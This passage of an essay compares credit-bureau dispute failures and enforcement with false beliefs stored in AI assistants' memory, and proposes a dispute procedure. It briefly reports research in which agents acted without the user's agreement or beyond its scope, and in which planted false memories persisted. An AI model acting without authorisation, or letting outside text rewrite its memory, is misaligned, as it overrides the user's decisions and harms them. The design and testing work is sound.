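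The Supreme Court limited such cases in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). As in Cortez's case, TransUnion had compared only names and wrongly flagged people as possible matches for the same government list. It had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 class members, but had not sent out the others' files during the relevant period. The Court held that only the 1,853 could sue over TransUnion's failure to use reasonable procedures.

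Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. The Court compared the errors to defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim learn of the false statement. The Court wrote that an inaccuracy in an internal file that no third party sees "causes no concrete harm", as quoted by the legal publisher JD Supra. It also refused to award damages for the risk of TransUnion sending out the errors later.

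The two groups had the same error in their files, and TransUnion had been equally careless with both. It avoided paying 77% of the class because no business had happened to request their reports. There is an argument for the ruling, since a person whose file nobody read hasn't lost a loan because of it, but it gives bureaus less reason to fix an error before it does damage. A later Ninth Circuit decision makes class actions harder still. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, class members not named in the suit must now prove their right to sue before trial.

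Errors that reach lenders can still be expensive for credit bureaus. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a case about a coding error that allegedly altered credit scores sent to third parties over about three weeks in 2022. The settlement is more than six times the penalty the CFPB imposed on Equifax for its handling of disputes. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that consumer-protection lawsuits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit-reporting cases. Errors cost bureaus most when they reach a lender and affect many people at once, whereas a badly handled dispute usually affects one person, who must then prove the error herself.

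### The CFPB's case against Experian

A regulator can act without finding a consumer who has lost a loan. On 7 January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian over what it called "sham investigations". Many of the allegations resemble the findings against Equifax, including heavy reliance on furnishers and letters that don't explain the result. In some letters, Experian allegedly told people that an item "was either updated or deleted", without saying which.

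Other allegations suggest that Experian covered up bad data. Furnishers sometimes sent replies that made no sense, such as an overdue balance larger than the total debt. The CFPB says Experian sometimes changed these figures by preset rules until they looked consistent, without asking the furnisher what was true. Experian also stopped a furnisher from reporting a deleted debt again, but did not stop a new owner of the debt from reporting it. Between January 2018 and October 2021, it allegedly failed to forward more than two million disputes to furnishers within the required five business days. If Experian received a million disputes a month then, as it does now, that was about 4% of them.

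Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. Law360 reported that the company argued in court that the suit was an "attempt to legislate through enforcement".

The case was still open at the last step listed on the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. In March 2025 the judge refused the CFPB's request to pause the case while the agency's new leadership reviewed the claims. In August the judge dismissed some claims as too late, because Experian's parent company, not Experian itself, had signed the agreement extending the deadline. The CFPB amended its complaint, and in October the judge let the case proceed. In January 2026 the judge struck out some of Experian's defences, and the two sides were still gathering evidence.

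### The CFPB's retreat

The Experian suit is an exception. In February 2025 Russell Vought, a White House official, became the CFPB's acting director and ordered a halt to nearly all its work. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, counts six enforcement actions with credit-reporting claims that the agency dropped. Jacobs found that the CFPB had also approved an action against TransUnion in July 2024, similar to the one against Equifax, but never brought it. Settlement talks ended soon after the change of administration.

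The CFPB also tried to fire nearly two-thirds of its employees, but an appeals court blocked it (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In July 2026 a judge put the mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). The agency therefore still has staff who could enforce the law, but Goodwin did not expect it to propose new credit-reporting rules in 2026.

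Others may take over some of the CFPB's work. In February 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked California's financial regulator to examine the bureaus and bring cases against them, arguing that the CFPB had been "sidelined". But outsiders will find it harder to spot problems because the CFPB has decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

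### Did bureaus correct less when the pressure fell?

People sent the CFPB 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025, 88% of all the complaints it received. About 5.1 million were about the three national bureaus. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a change to a report, and 51% with only an explanation. Most of the rest got an administrative response, which a company can use in cases such as when it suspects fraud.

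These figures count complaints, not people, and a single submission can produce up to four. They also depend heavily on who decides to complain. Georgia had about 4,300 credit-reporting complaints per 100,000 residents and Vermont about 150, using 2020 census populations. Georgia's credit reports are very unlikely to contain 29 times as many errors as Vermont's. Debt, identity theft and credit-repair firms may all be more common in Georgia.

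It is more useful to compare how the same bureaus responded over time. In 2021 all three mostly gave administrative responses. They began to address people's actual concerns in 2022, the year the CFPB publicly criticised them. Jacobs found that the share of complaints ending in relief eventually reached about ten times its 2020 level. Then the CFPB withdrew, and the bureaus diverged:

| Bureau | Position with the CFPB in 2025 | Complaints ending in relief |
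|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Under an order to reform its dispute process | No similar decline |
| TransUnion | Planned action never brought | About half the earlier rate by October 2025 |
| Experian | Facing a lawsuit | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |

The three companies have much the same customers and follow the same law, so this is good evidence that enforcement matters. It also suggests that a binding order has more effect than a pending lawsuit.

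Some of the decline may come from changes in how companies label their responses. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to a separate internal channel. The CFPB found in 2026 that companies had been using different definitions of relief. The Equifax order doesn't specifically mention complaints made through the CFPB.

Still, a rise in baseless complaints doesn't easily explain Experian's figure. If the three bureaus received equal numbers of complaints and Experian granted almost no relief, the other two granted nearly all of the 2.1 million cases of relief in 2025, which means they granted relief for roughly 60% of their complaints. People often complain to several bureaus about the same debt, so their complaints are unlikely to have been valid that often at two bureaus and almost never at the third. Experian either stopped making many corrections or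 stopped recording them as relief.

The bureaus' records of earlier disputes are just as inconsistent. About 90% of the people whose complaints the CFPB examined said they had already disputed the item with the bureau. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), Experian's records showed an earlier dispute at least that often for most of the period from January 2024 to June 2025. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. These differences could soon matter because the CFPB is considering letting bureaus return complaints from people who have not disputed the item first. If each bureau relied on its own records, TransUnion could send back about 70% of these complaints and Experian hardly any.

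### When the user is the customer

Users often pay for their assistant, and the company wants to keep even those who don't. A subscriber who hates mushrooms may cancel if the assistant keeps suggesting them, so the company has a reason to correct errors that annoy users. It has less reason to look for errors like Dana's, because she won't cancel over cautious mortgage advice that she thinks is prudent.

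Advertising gives the company a second kind of customer. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. It selects them partly by the subject of the conversation, though it says it does not give advertisers the conversations. Advertisers gain nothing from false beliefs about users, so they too would want those corrected. Their interests conflict with the user's when a belief is true but unwelcome. For example, a wine merchant would pay more to reach Marek if the assistant remembered that he drank a bottle most nights. This kind of use made Monteiro and colleagues' participants uncomfortable.

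Users can switch to another assistant, but they may lose a useful memory by doing so. After two years an assistant may have stored a user's diet, job, writing style and unfinished projects. Explaining all this to a new assistant is a lot of work to escape one false belief. The work grows the longer a user stays, so the users about whom a company stores the most may be the least likely to leave over an error. Importing a summary into a rival assistant saves much of this work, but the summary can carry over the false belief.

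An employee using an assistant at work has much less choice. The employer pays for the product, selects it and may control whether memory is on. Depending on the plan, it may also be able to obtain employees' conversations. An employee whose manager reads the assistant's record that he "puts things off" is in much the same position as someone with a false debt on a credit report, because he didn't choose the company that holds the record and the person who sees it can make decisions about him.

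### Cheaper evidence and fewer false disputes

If the provider still has the original chat, checking a disputed memory against it costs very little. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, having a model read a 5,000-token chat costs 2.5 cents. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and spends six minutes on a dispute costs $2, or 80 times as much. Even if it used several models and had them read other relevant chats, the provider could afford to examine disputes that a bureau would process automatically. Bureaus could also use AI to read consumers' documents, which weakens their argument that careful checks cost too much.

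The advantage is smaller when the belief came from a file or email that someone else wrote. If a dispute needed human review, it would cost an assistant company as much as it costs a bureau.

Assistants are also unlikely to face mass disputes, because users seldom gain anything by disputing a true belief unless it restricts what they can do, as an age estimate might. If landlords or insurers started to rely on assistants' beliefs, people would have a reason to dispute true ones, and companies would probably start charging to do it for them.

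### When a belief reaches someone else

When a belief affects only the assistant's answers, the user has a chance to reject it before it does harm. Dana can ignore the advice to wait a year. But assistants increasingly write emails, fill in forms and make bookings, and Jarin and colleagues showed that Gemini could put stored details into messages to other people.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to email a mortgage broker, and it writes that she is "currently in financial difficulty but hopes to buy next year". The broker offers her only expensive loans. The assistant's false belief has hurt her as a false item on a credit report would, except that the broker has no duty to tell her where the information came from. If she let the assistant send the email without showing it to her, she may not know about the sentence. Correcting the assistant's memory won't change the broker's opinion, so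 she would also have to contact the broker.

An assistant could prevent much of this by showing the user any personal claim before sending it to someone who will make a decision about her. That would slow the assistant down, and people delegate their email to save time. But few emails contain a claim about the sender's finances, health or reliability, so it wouldn't need to interrupt her often.

### What the user can enforce

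In the European Union, the GDPR's right to correction applies to personal data in an assistant's memory. A user whose request fails can complain to a data-protection authority or sue, and can claim compensation for damage, including distress. An employee using a work account would normally send the request to the employer, which is usually responsible for the data.

European complaints about chatbots have mostly concerned information about people that a model generates from its training, which is much harder to correct than a saved memory. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date. It could filter certain requests that included his name, but this would also have blocked other information about him.

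In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had invented a story that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed it with true details such as his home town. The addition of web search had already stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. OpenAI would have a much weaker technical excuse for leaving "Dana is in financial difficulty" in a list of memories, since it can edit or delete that sentence directly.

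California's right to correction also covers inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone. But a user who gets a poor response generally can't sue and has to rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act. Many other states have a similar right that only public officials can enforce. Federal law provides no general right to correct what a company stores about someone.

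The Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply to an assistant's beliefs about its user, but it rarely would today. The Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers, for a fee, to supply reports to others. The reports can concern a person's character or way of life as well as their debts, if the recipient uses them to decide on matters such as credit, insurance or employment. A belief such as "User puts things off" could therefore qualify, but an assistant company normally stores it to answer the user, not to sell reports about them.

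A company that used people's chats to sell landlords assessments of prospective tenants would probably fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2012 the FTC applied the Act to Spokeo, which compiled profiles of people from online and other sources, because it had marketed them to employers for screening job applicants. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle. An assistant company might rely on the Act's exception for information about a firm's own dealings with a consumer, but a conclusion about someone's reliability as a tenant goes well beyond a record of those dealings. An email that the assistant sends to a broker at Dana's request is different because the assistant is acting for her and nobody is buying a report.

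Even if Congress gave users a right to correct an assistant's memory, the *Ramirez* ruling would probably stop them from winning damages in federal court merely because the assistant had stored a false belief. Dana would have a better case if she could show that the advice to wait cost her money, for instance because prices rose before she bought. State courts don't have to follow the same limit on who can sue, and a regulator could order the company to fix the memory before anyone lost money.

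## A dispute procedure for an assistant's memory

A company can let users dispute an assistant's beliefs before any law requires it. It can learn from the designers of teaching software, who have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An intelligent tutoring system adapts its lessons to each student using a learner model, which is an estimate of what the student knows. These estimates are sometimes wrong, so researchers built systems that let students see and dispute them.

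### Students who argued with their tutor

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, calls a user model "scrutable" if the person it describes can examine it, see how the system reached its conclusions and influence them. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes two such systems by Kay and colleagues. One listed the evidence behind its estimates, such as which lecture slides a student had viewed and for how long. The other highlighted text it had included or left out because of the model, with explanations such as "This was included because your level was: basic". Its users could also edit the model directly.

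Susan Bull and Helen Pain preferred negotiation. Their system, Mr Collins, kept two estimates of what the student knew, one from the student and one from the tutor. Each could challenge the other's estimate, offer evidence or suggest a compromise. If they could not agree, the system kept both estimates and showed them to the student. *Did I Say What I Think I Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) reports a preliminary evaluation in which students were willing to inspect the model of their knowledge and challenged it when they disagreed.

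A later system let children argue with a chatbot. Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children’s Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested it on 25 British pupils aged 10 and 11, using six science topics. For each topic, the system stored the child's confidence and its own estimate of the child's knowledge as numbers between 0 and 1, which it displayed as low, moderate, good or high. Children could change their own rating, but the system's estimate changed only when they answered test questions:

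new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × result

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the latest answer counts. If α is 0.3, a child with an estimate of 0.2 rises to 0.44 after one right answer and to 0.61 after two, which takes her from "low" to "good". In one exchange, the chatbot explained that it rated a child's knowledge of evaporation as low because the child had answered three of four questions wrong. After the child asked for more questions and got two right, the system raised its estimate to "good".

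Some of the children had the chatbot, and the others could only compare the two ratings and answer questions. After two sessions, the average number of topics on which a child and the system disagreed had fallen from 3.88 to 1.52. It fell by 3.15 with the chatbot and by 1.5 without it, even though the children without it answered more questions. Raising disagreements openly seems to resolve more of them than just displaying them.

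However, a child and the system could agree on an estimate that was wrong. The child could end a disagreement by adopting the system's estimate, and the chatbot listed this option first. Kerly and Bull did not compare the final models with a separate test of what the children knew. An assistant that is wrong could also wear its user down by repeatedly raising a disagreement.

A better test is to plant errors in a model and see whether people correct them. Britland did this in *Accuracy of a Learner’s Edits, to Their Learner Model* with 20 students who had taken a C programming course. The system inferred what each student believed about six topics, then secretly reversed two of its conclusions. One reversal attributed a misconception to the student, and the other attributed knowledge the student had not shown. Fifteen students at least partly corrected the unflattering error, but nobody corrected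 the flattering one.

Vanity may be only part of the explanation. The flattering entry wrongly listed the student as believing a true statement about C, so some students may have left it alone because the statement was true. All but three of the edits moved the model towards the right answer about C, which suggests that many students treated the editing as a test. Still, the FTC's participants also disputed mostly negative items in their credit reports. If an assistant wrongly believes that a user is an experienced investor, the user may never complain.

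### Recording sources and agreements

An assistant can't test whether Dana is short of money the way a tutoring system can test what a student knows by setting another question. It has to rely on what people said and wrote, so its memory must record who said what. Two designs from 2026 do this in different ways.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents, AI systems that work on the same software over many sessions. A language model reads each session and proposes facts, such as which database a payment service uses. Fixed rules then determine what happens to those facts. The rules rank the user's statements, the output of software tools and changes to the code as most trustworthy, followed by documents and then the assistant's own messages.

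Suppose the user says the service runs on version 14 of a database, and an old document lists version 12. LEDGER keeps 14 as the current value and files 12 as disputed, so it never uses 12 in an answer. If a log later shows a move to version 16, LEDGER adds an end date to the entry for 14 and creates an entry for 16, so it can still report which version the service used last month. If the assistant guesses a version before anyone has stated one, LEDGER stores the guess as unconfirmed.

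When the user asks LEDGER to forget the database, it erases the current and past values. It keeps a marker showing that it deleted something about the service's database, but not what it deleted. An extended version, LEDGER+EP, also stores the original messages and deletes those that mention an erased value. The table compares this version with giving the model the entire past conversation. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions in both cases.

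| Result | Entire conversation | LEDGER+EP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in the tests used during development | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| Correct answers in new tests | 83.3% | 91.1% |
| Questions for which the model received an outdated or untrusted value | 249 of 512 | 16 of 512 |
| Questions for which the model received a deleted value | 46 | 0 |

Islam and colleagues built these tests around the same ranking of sources, so the results can't show whether that ranking is right. On an independent set of 210 questions about long chats, a variant of LEDGER+EP scored 74.8%, the same as giving the model the full conversation, but used about 1% as much text.

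LEDGER might not have prevented the mistake about Dana. Before it accepts a fact, it checks that the value appears in the source message, but a value can pass this check even if the sentence is about something else. "Cannot keep up with loan payments" could pass because Dana did write about loan payments, though they were her brother's. However, LEDGER would not have counted the assistant's own cautious mortgage advice as evidence that she was short of money.

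The second design, the Grounding Layer, records whether the user agreed to something. Chen and colleagues found that agents store ignored proposals as facts, and they developed the design to prevent this. "Grounding" here means establishing something between two speakers, not finding support for a belief in a text.

The Grounding Layer lists each arrangement with its content, who proposed it, the supporting dialogue, any earlier version, and the situations it covers. It also marks each one as confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised or rejected. A proposal by the assistant stays pending until the user accepts it. Before the assistant does something with consequences, such as sending a message, one check compares the action with the list and another searches the original dialogue for relevant exchanges. If the user has not agreed, the assistant must ask first.

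Recording the scope matters because people often agree to only part of a proposal. In one test, the assistant suggested using video for future calls, and the user replied, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." Three of the four models also set up a video call with someone else, although they had the full conversation.

Chen and colleagues tested the Grounding Layer with two models and five kinds of memory. They used pairs of cases, one in which the user had agreed and the agent had to act, and one in which the user had not agreed and the agent had to ask. The agents handled both cases correctly in 6–21% of pairs without the Grounding Layer and in 36–56% with it. Unauthorised actions fell from 22–57% of the relevant cases to 8–13%.

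Much of this gain may come from checking the dialogue before acting, with or without a list. With one kind of memory, the researchers compared the Grounding Layer with the same checks without the list. Adding the list raised the share of correct pairs from 27% to 44% for the DeepSeek model. For the Qwen model, the rise from 36% to 41% was too small to rule out chance. A weakness of the design is that the agent still acts if the first check breaks down. For a payment or an irreversible booking, it should stop and ask the user.

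### What a belief record contains

A record of a belief about a user needs six fields. The table shows them for the two false beliefs about Dana, with invented dates.

| Field | Saved memory | Line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Dana is in financial difficulty | Dana is anxious about money |
| Kind | Personal circumstances | State of mind |
| Provenance | Dana's request for a hardship letter | The saved memory |
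| Asserted by | The assistant | The assistant |
| Date | Evidence and entry: 10 February | Evidence: 10 February; entry: 3 March |
| Status | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The kind of belief determines what happens if a dispute doesn't settle whether the belief is true. The provenance field can point to a message, a file or another belief, so the system can find everything based on a mistake. The date field records when the evidence appeared and when the entry was made, so that a repeated misreading of old evidence doesn't look like new evidence. The status can be unconfirmed, confirmed, disputed, corrected, or restricted to certain uses.

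The field for who asserted the belief is separate from the provenance because a message from Dana can contain somebody else's words. Tutoring systems face this problem when classmates assess each other. Bull and Al-Shanfari, in *Negotiating Individual Learner Models in Contexts of Peer Assessment and Group Learning*, propose letting students correct such entries through negotiation. An assistant that reads email will collect other people's opinions of its user, and it should record whose they are.

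The record can show that a belief is poorly supported before anyone complains. The line about anxiety cites no message from Dana, only another unconfirmed belief. A rule could stop the assistant from using such a line until it finds independent evidence or asks the user. The user can still have a readable summary, as long as each sentence links to the records behind it.

### The procedure

1. The user objects in her own words, and the assistant shows her which belief it thinks she means.
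2. The assistant stops using that belief and anything based on it until the dispute ends, unless the belief protects someone.
3. The system goes back to the original message or file, and a model that has not seen the belief reads it.
4. The system decides. If doubt remains, a default set by the kind of belief applies.
5. The system re-examines every belief based on the disputed one.
6. The assistant checks what is now stored and shows the user the old and new wording.
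7. The system marks the source so that it cannot draw the same conclusion from it again.
8. If the user still disagrees, a different checker reviews the dispute from the beginning.

The system could complete the first seven steps within the conversation, since finding and reading an old chat takes little time. The eighth may take days if it involves a person.

### Dana's dispute

Dana received the cautious mortgage advice on 25 March. In May she asks again how much she can borrow, and this time the assistant explains that it is suggesting a smaller loan because it has a note that she is in financial difficulty. She replies that her brother was the one in difficulty.

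This counts as a dispute, so Dana doesn't have to find a form or choose a code. The assistant shows her the saved memory and asks whether it's the one she means. It needs to ask because software often fails to match people's words to the right record. In the development tests, 20 of the basic LEDGER's 47 failures happened because it didn't connect a question to a stored fact. The assistant should accept the objection only from Dana. If it obeyed corrections in emails or pasted documents, anyone who wrote to her could change its memory.

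The assistant then marks the memory as disputed and stops using both it and the line about anxiety, which it can find because that line cites the memory. If Dana wants a mortgage estimate straight away, the assistant can ask for her income and debts. But the assistant has to keep applying a belief that protects someone until the check is finished, or a teenager could remove an age restriction just by objecting.

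Next, a second model reads the February chat without seeing the memory. It must read Dana's request as well as the letter, because the letter is written in her brother's voice and says "I have lost my job". A model that read only the letter could easily repeat the original mistake.

Going back to the chat matters because a false record is convincing. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted wrong facts in an AI system's memory and tracked them through later conversation. Eighty per cent remained at the end, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers quoted an affected record. When the model that had built the memory looked for mistakes without knowing whether its answer was wrong, it found none in two thirds of these cases. When it knew the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to how it had used the record, since the record seemed to support the answer. Dana's objection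 alerts the system that something is wrong, but the system still has to check the memory against the original chat.

The February chat supports Dana, so the decision is easy. If she had deleted it, her word would still be enough. For other kinds of belief, such as an age estimate, the procedure could require proof by default. Here, the assistant proposes a new statement, "Dana's brother has lost his job and cannot keep up with his loan payments", and records it as something Dana reported. She can confirm it or ask the assistant to keep nothing about him. The assistant doesn't record that her own finances are sound, since she hasn't said so.

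The line "Dana is anxious about money" now has no supporting evidence, so the system deletes it. If Dana had written in April that she was lying awake over the mortgage, the system could instead record that she was worried about the mortgage in April and cite that message, but it still shouldn't describe her as an anxious person.

The assistant also looks for answers that relied on the mistake. It tells Dana that its 25 March advice was one of them and offers a new calculation. If it had mentioned her supposed difficulty in an email to a mortgage broker, it would tell her which broker and offer to draft a correction.

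The assistant then rereads the stored records and shows Dana the old and new wording, marking the correction as pending if an old copy is still in use.

To keep the error from returning, the system marks the hardship letter as about Dana's brother. It also marks the reply of 25 March so that it can't count as evidence about her finances in a later rewrite.

Dana has no reason to ask for a second review now, but she would if the first checker had read only the letter and rejected her objection. The second checker should be a person or a model from another company, because related models may misread a message in the same way. This checker should receive the full chat and Dana's own words, but not the first decision. If the second checker also disagreed with her, the system could keep both views on record, as Mr Collins did. The assistant should then follow Dana's view if the belief affects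 only the advice she receives.

### How an outsider could test it

An outside tester can open accounts for invented people and so know exactly what is true about them. For example, one persona asks for vegetarian recipes and says she is vegetarian. Over several weeks, the assistant may conclude that she avoids steakhouses and cares about animal welfare. She then explains that her sister is the vegetarian. The tester checks whether the original belief and the conclusions drawn from it still appear in the assistant's memory or new answers.

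Correcting a record may not change the assistant's answers, so the tester has to check them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) tested a film recommender that uses a written profile of the user's tastes, which the user can read and edit. Changing a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers raised the predicted ratings of 330 films by about the same amount in every genre, and the share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%. The paper attributes this to the recommender's training, which taught it to predict ratings rather than rank films for a particular person.

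To measure how far an assistant honours corrections in later chats, the tester can ask the same question from three accounts. Suppose it recommends only vegetarian restaurants in 90% of answers on an account with the uncorrected belief and in 20% on one that never had it. If the figure on the corrected account is 34%, the correction has removed 80% of the effect:

(90 − 34) / (90 − 20) = 0.80

Without the other two accounts, the tester could mistake an ordinary vegetarian suggestion for a failed correction.

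The table lists four measures and how a poor system could still do well on each.

| Measure | What the tester does | How a poor system could do well |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections honoured in later chats | Asks questions that the old belief would influence | Stop using memory altogether |
| Beliefs that return after 30 days | Continues ordinary chats, then repeats the questions | Stop storing anything new |
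| Derived beliefs repaired | Checks conclusions based on the corrected belief | Delete everything on the subject |
| False corrections accepted | Disputes beliefs that are true | Reject every dispute |

The tester should therefore also count how many correct beliefs remain and how many valid corrections the company rejects. The tester should report the results for false corrections separately for each kind of belief, because an assistant can sensibly accept every false statement about mushrooms but not every false claim to be an adult.

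Testing whether corrected beliefs return takes many cases. If none of 100 corrected beliefs comes back, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 cases with no returns. The tester should also check soon after each correction whether the old belief is gone, because slow deletion by the company might otherwise be mistaken for a return.

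### Storing less and letting beliefs expire

A company could avoid many disputes by storing less. If ChatGPT had stored only what users explicitly asked it to remember, about 95% of the memories researchers examined would not have existed. This rule would have prevented Dana's false memory, but it would also have prevented most of the useful ones, and users would have to decide in advance what might matter later.

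Expiry is a less drastic option. Suppose an assistant stores ten beliefs a month and 4% of them are unsupported, the rate found in ChatGPT's memories. After two years it has 240 beliefs, of which 9.6 are unsupported on average. If every belief expires after three months, it has 30, of which 1.2 are unsupported. Expiry leaves far fewer errors, but the share of errors is still 4%, and the assistant also loses 87.5% of the supported beliefs.

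Expiry makes a memory more accurate when beliefs go out of date. A note about a trip should lapse soon after the trip, and a note about a passing mood should lapse even sooner. But a note about a penicillin allergy shouldn't expire just because the user hasn't mentioned it for a while. US credit law combines expiry with disputes. Most negative items must come off a credit report after seven years, but a consumer can dispute a false one immediately.

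A 30-day limit would have removed Dana's saved memory on 12 March, before she asked about a mortgage. But the summary line dates from 3 March, so a limit counted from then would have left it in place on 25 March. The background process could also have reread the February chat and restarted the 30 days. To prevent both problems, the assistant should count from the date of the original evidence, even for a belief derived from another belief.

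An assistant could sensibly let unconfirmed inferences expire quickly and keep confirmed facts and preferences until they are likely to be out of date. Expiry would protect people who never look at their records. But a false belief can cause harm before it expires, and the assistant may keep some false beliefs for years, so users would still need a way to dispute them.

### If few users ever look

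The strongest practical objection is that few people will ever inspect a record. Bull and Pain's students were willing to, but they were in a study of a system designed for that purpose. Most people use an assistant to get something else done. A procedure that started only on a settings page would probably help a few careful users and let the company claim that everyone had a remedy.

Users can start this procedure by correcting the assistant in conversation, without opening a settings page. The assistant can also mention a belief when it affects important advice, as it did with Dana's mortgage. The children in Kerly and Bull's study resolved more disagreements when the chatbot raised them. But an assistant should bring up its beliefs sparingly.

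A few disputes can also help many people if the company looks for patterns. Suppose an assistant stores a false memory about each of 1,000 users because they asked for help with a relative's money problems, and only 3% object. The company would receive 30 similar disputes, enough to notice the fault. It could then check the other 970 memories against the original chats and correct them without waiting for complaints.

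Automatic checks could find more errors, but they also introduce some. In one test, Jiang and colleagues' system checked every answer without knowing which were wrong. It fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong. An assistant that rewrote its memory this way would sometimes replace a true belief with a false one, and the user might never notice. A safer procedure would be to stop using a doubtful belief and ask the user about it the next time it matters.
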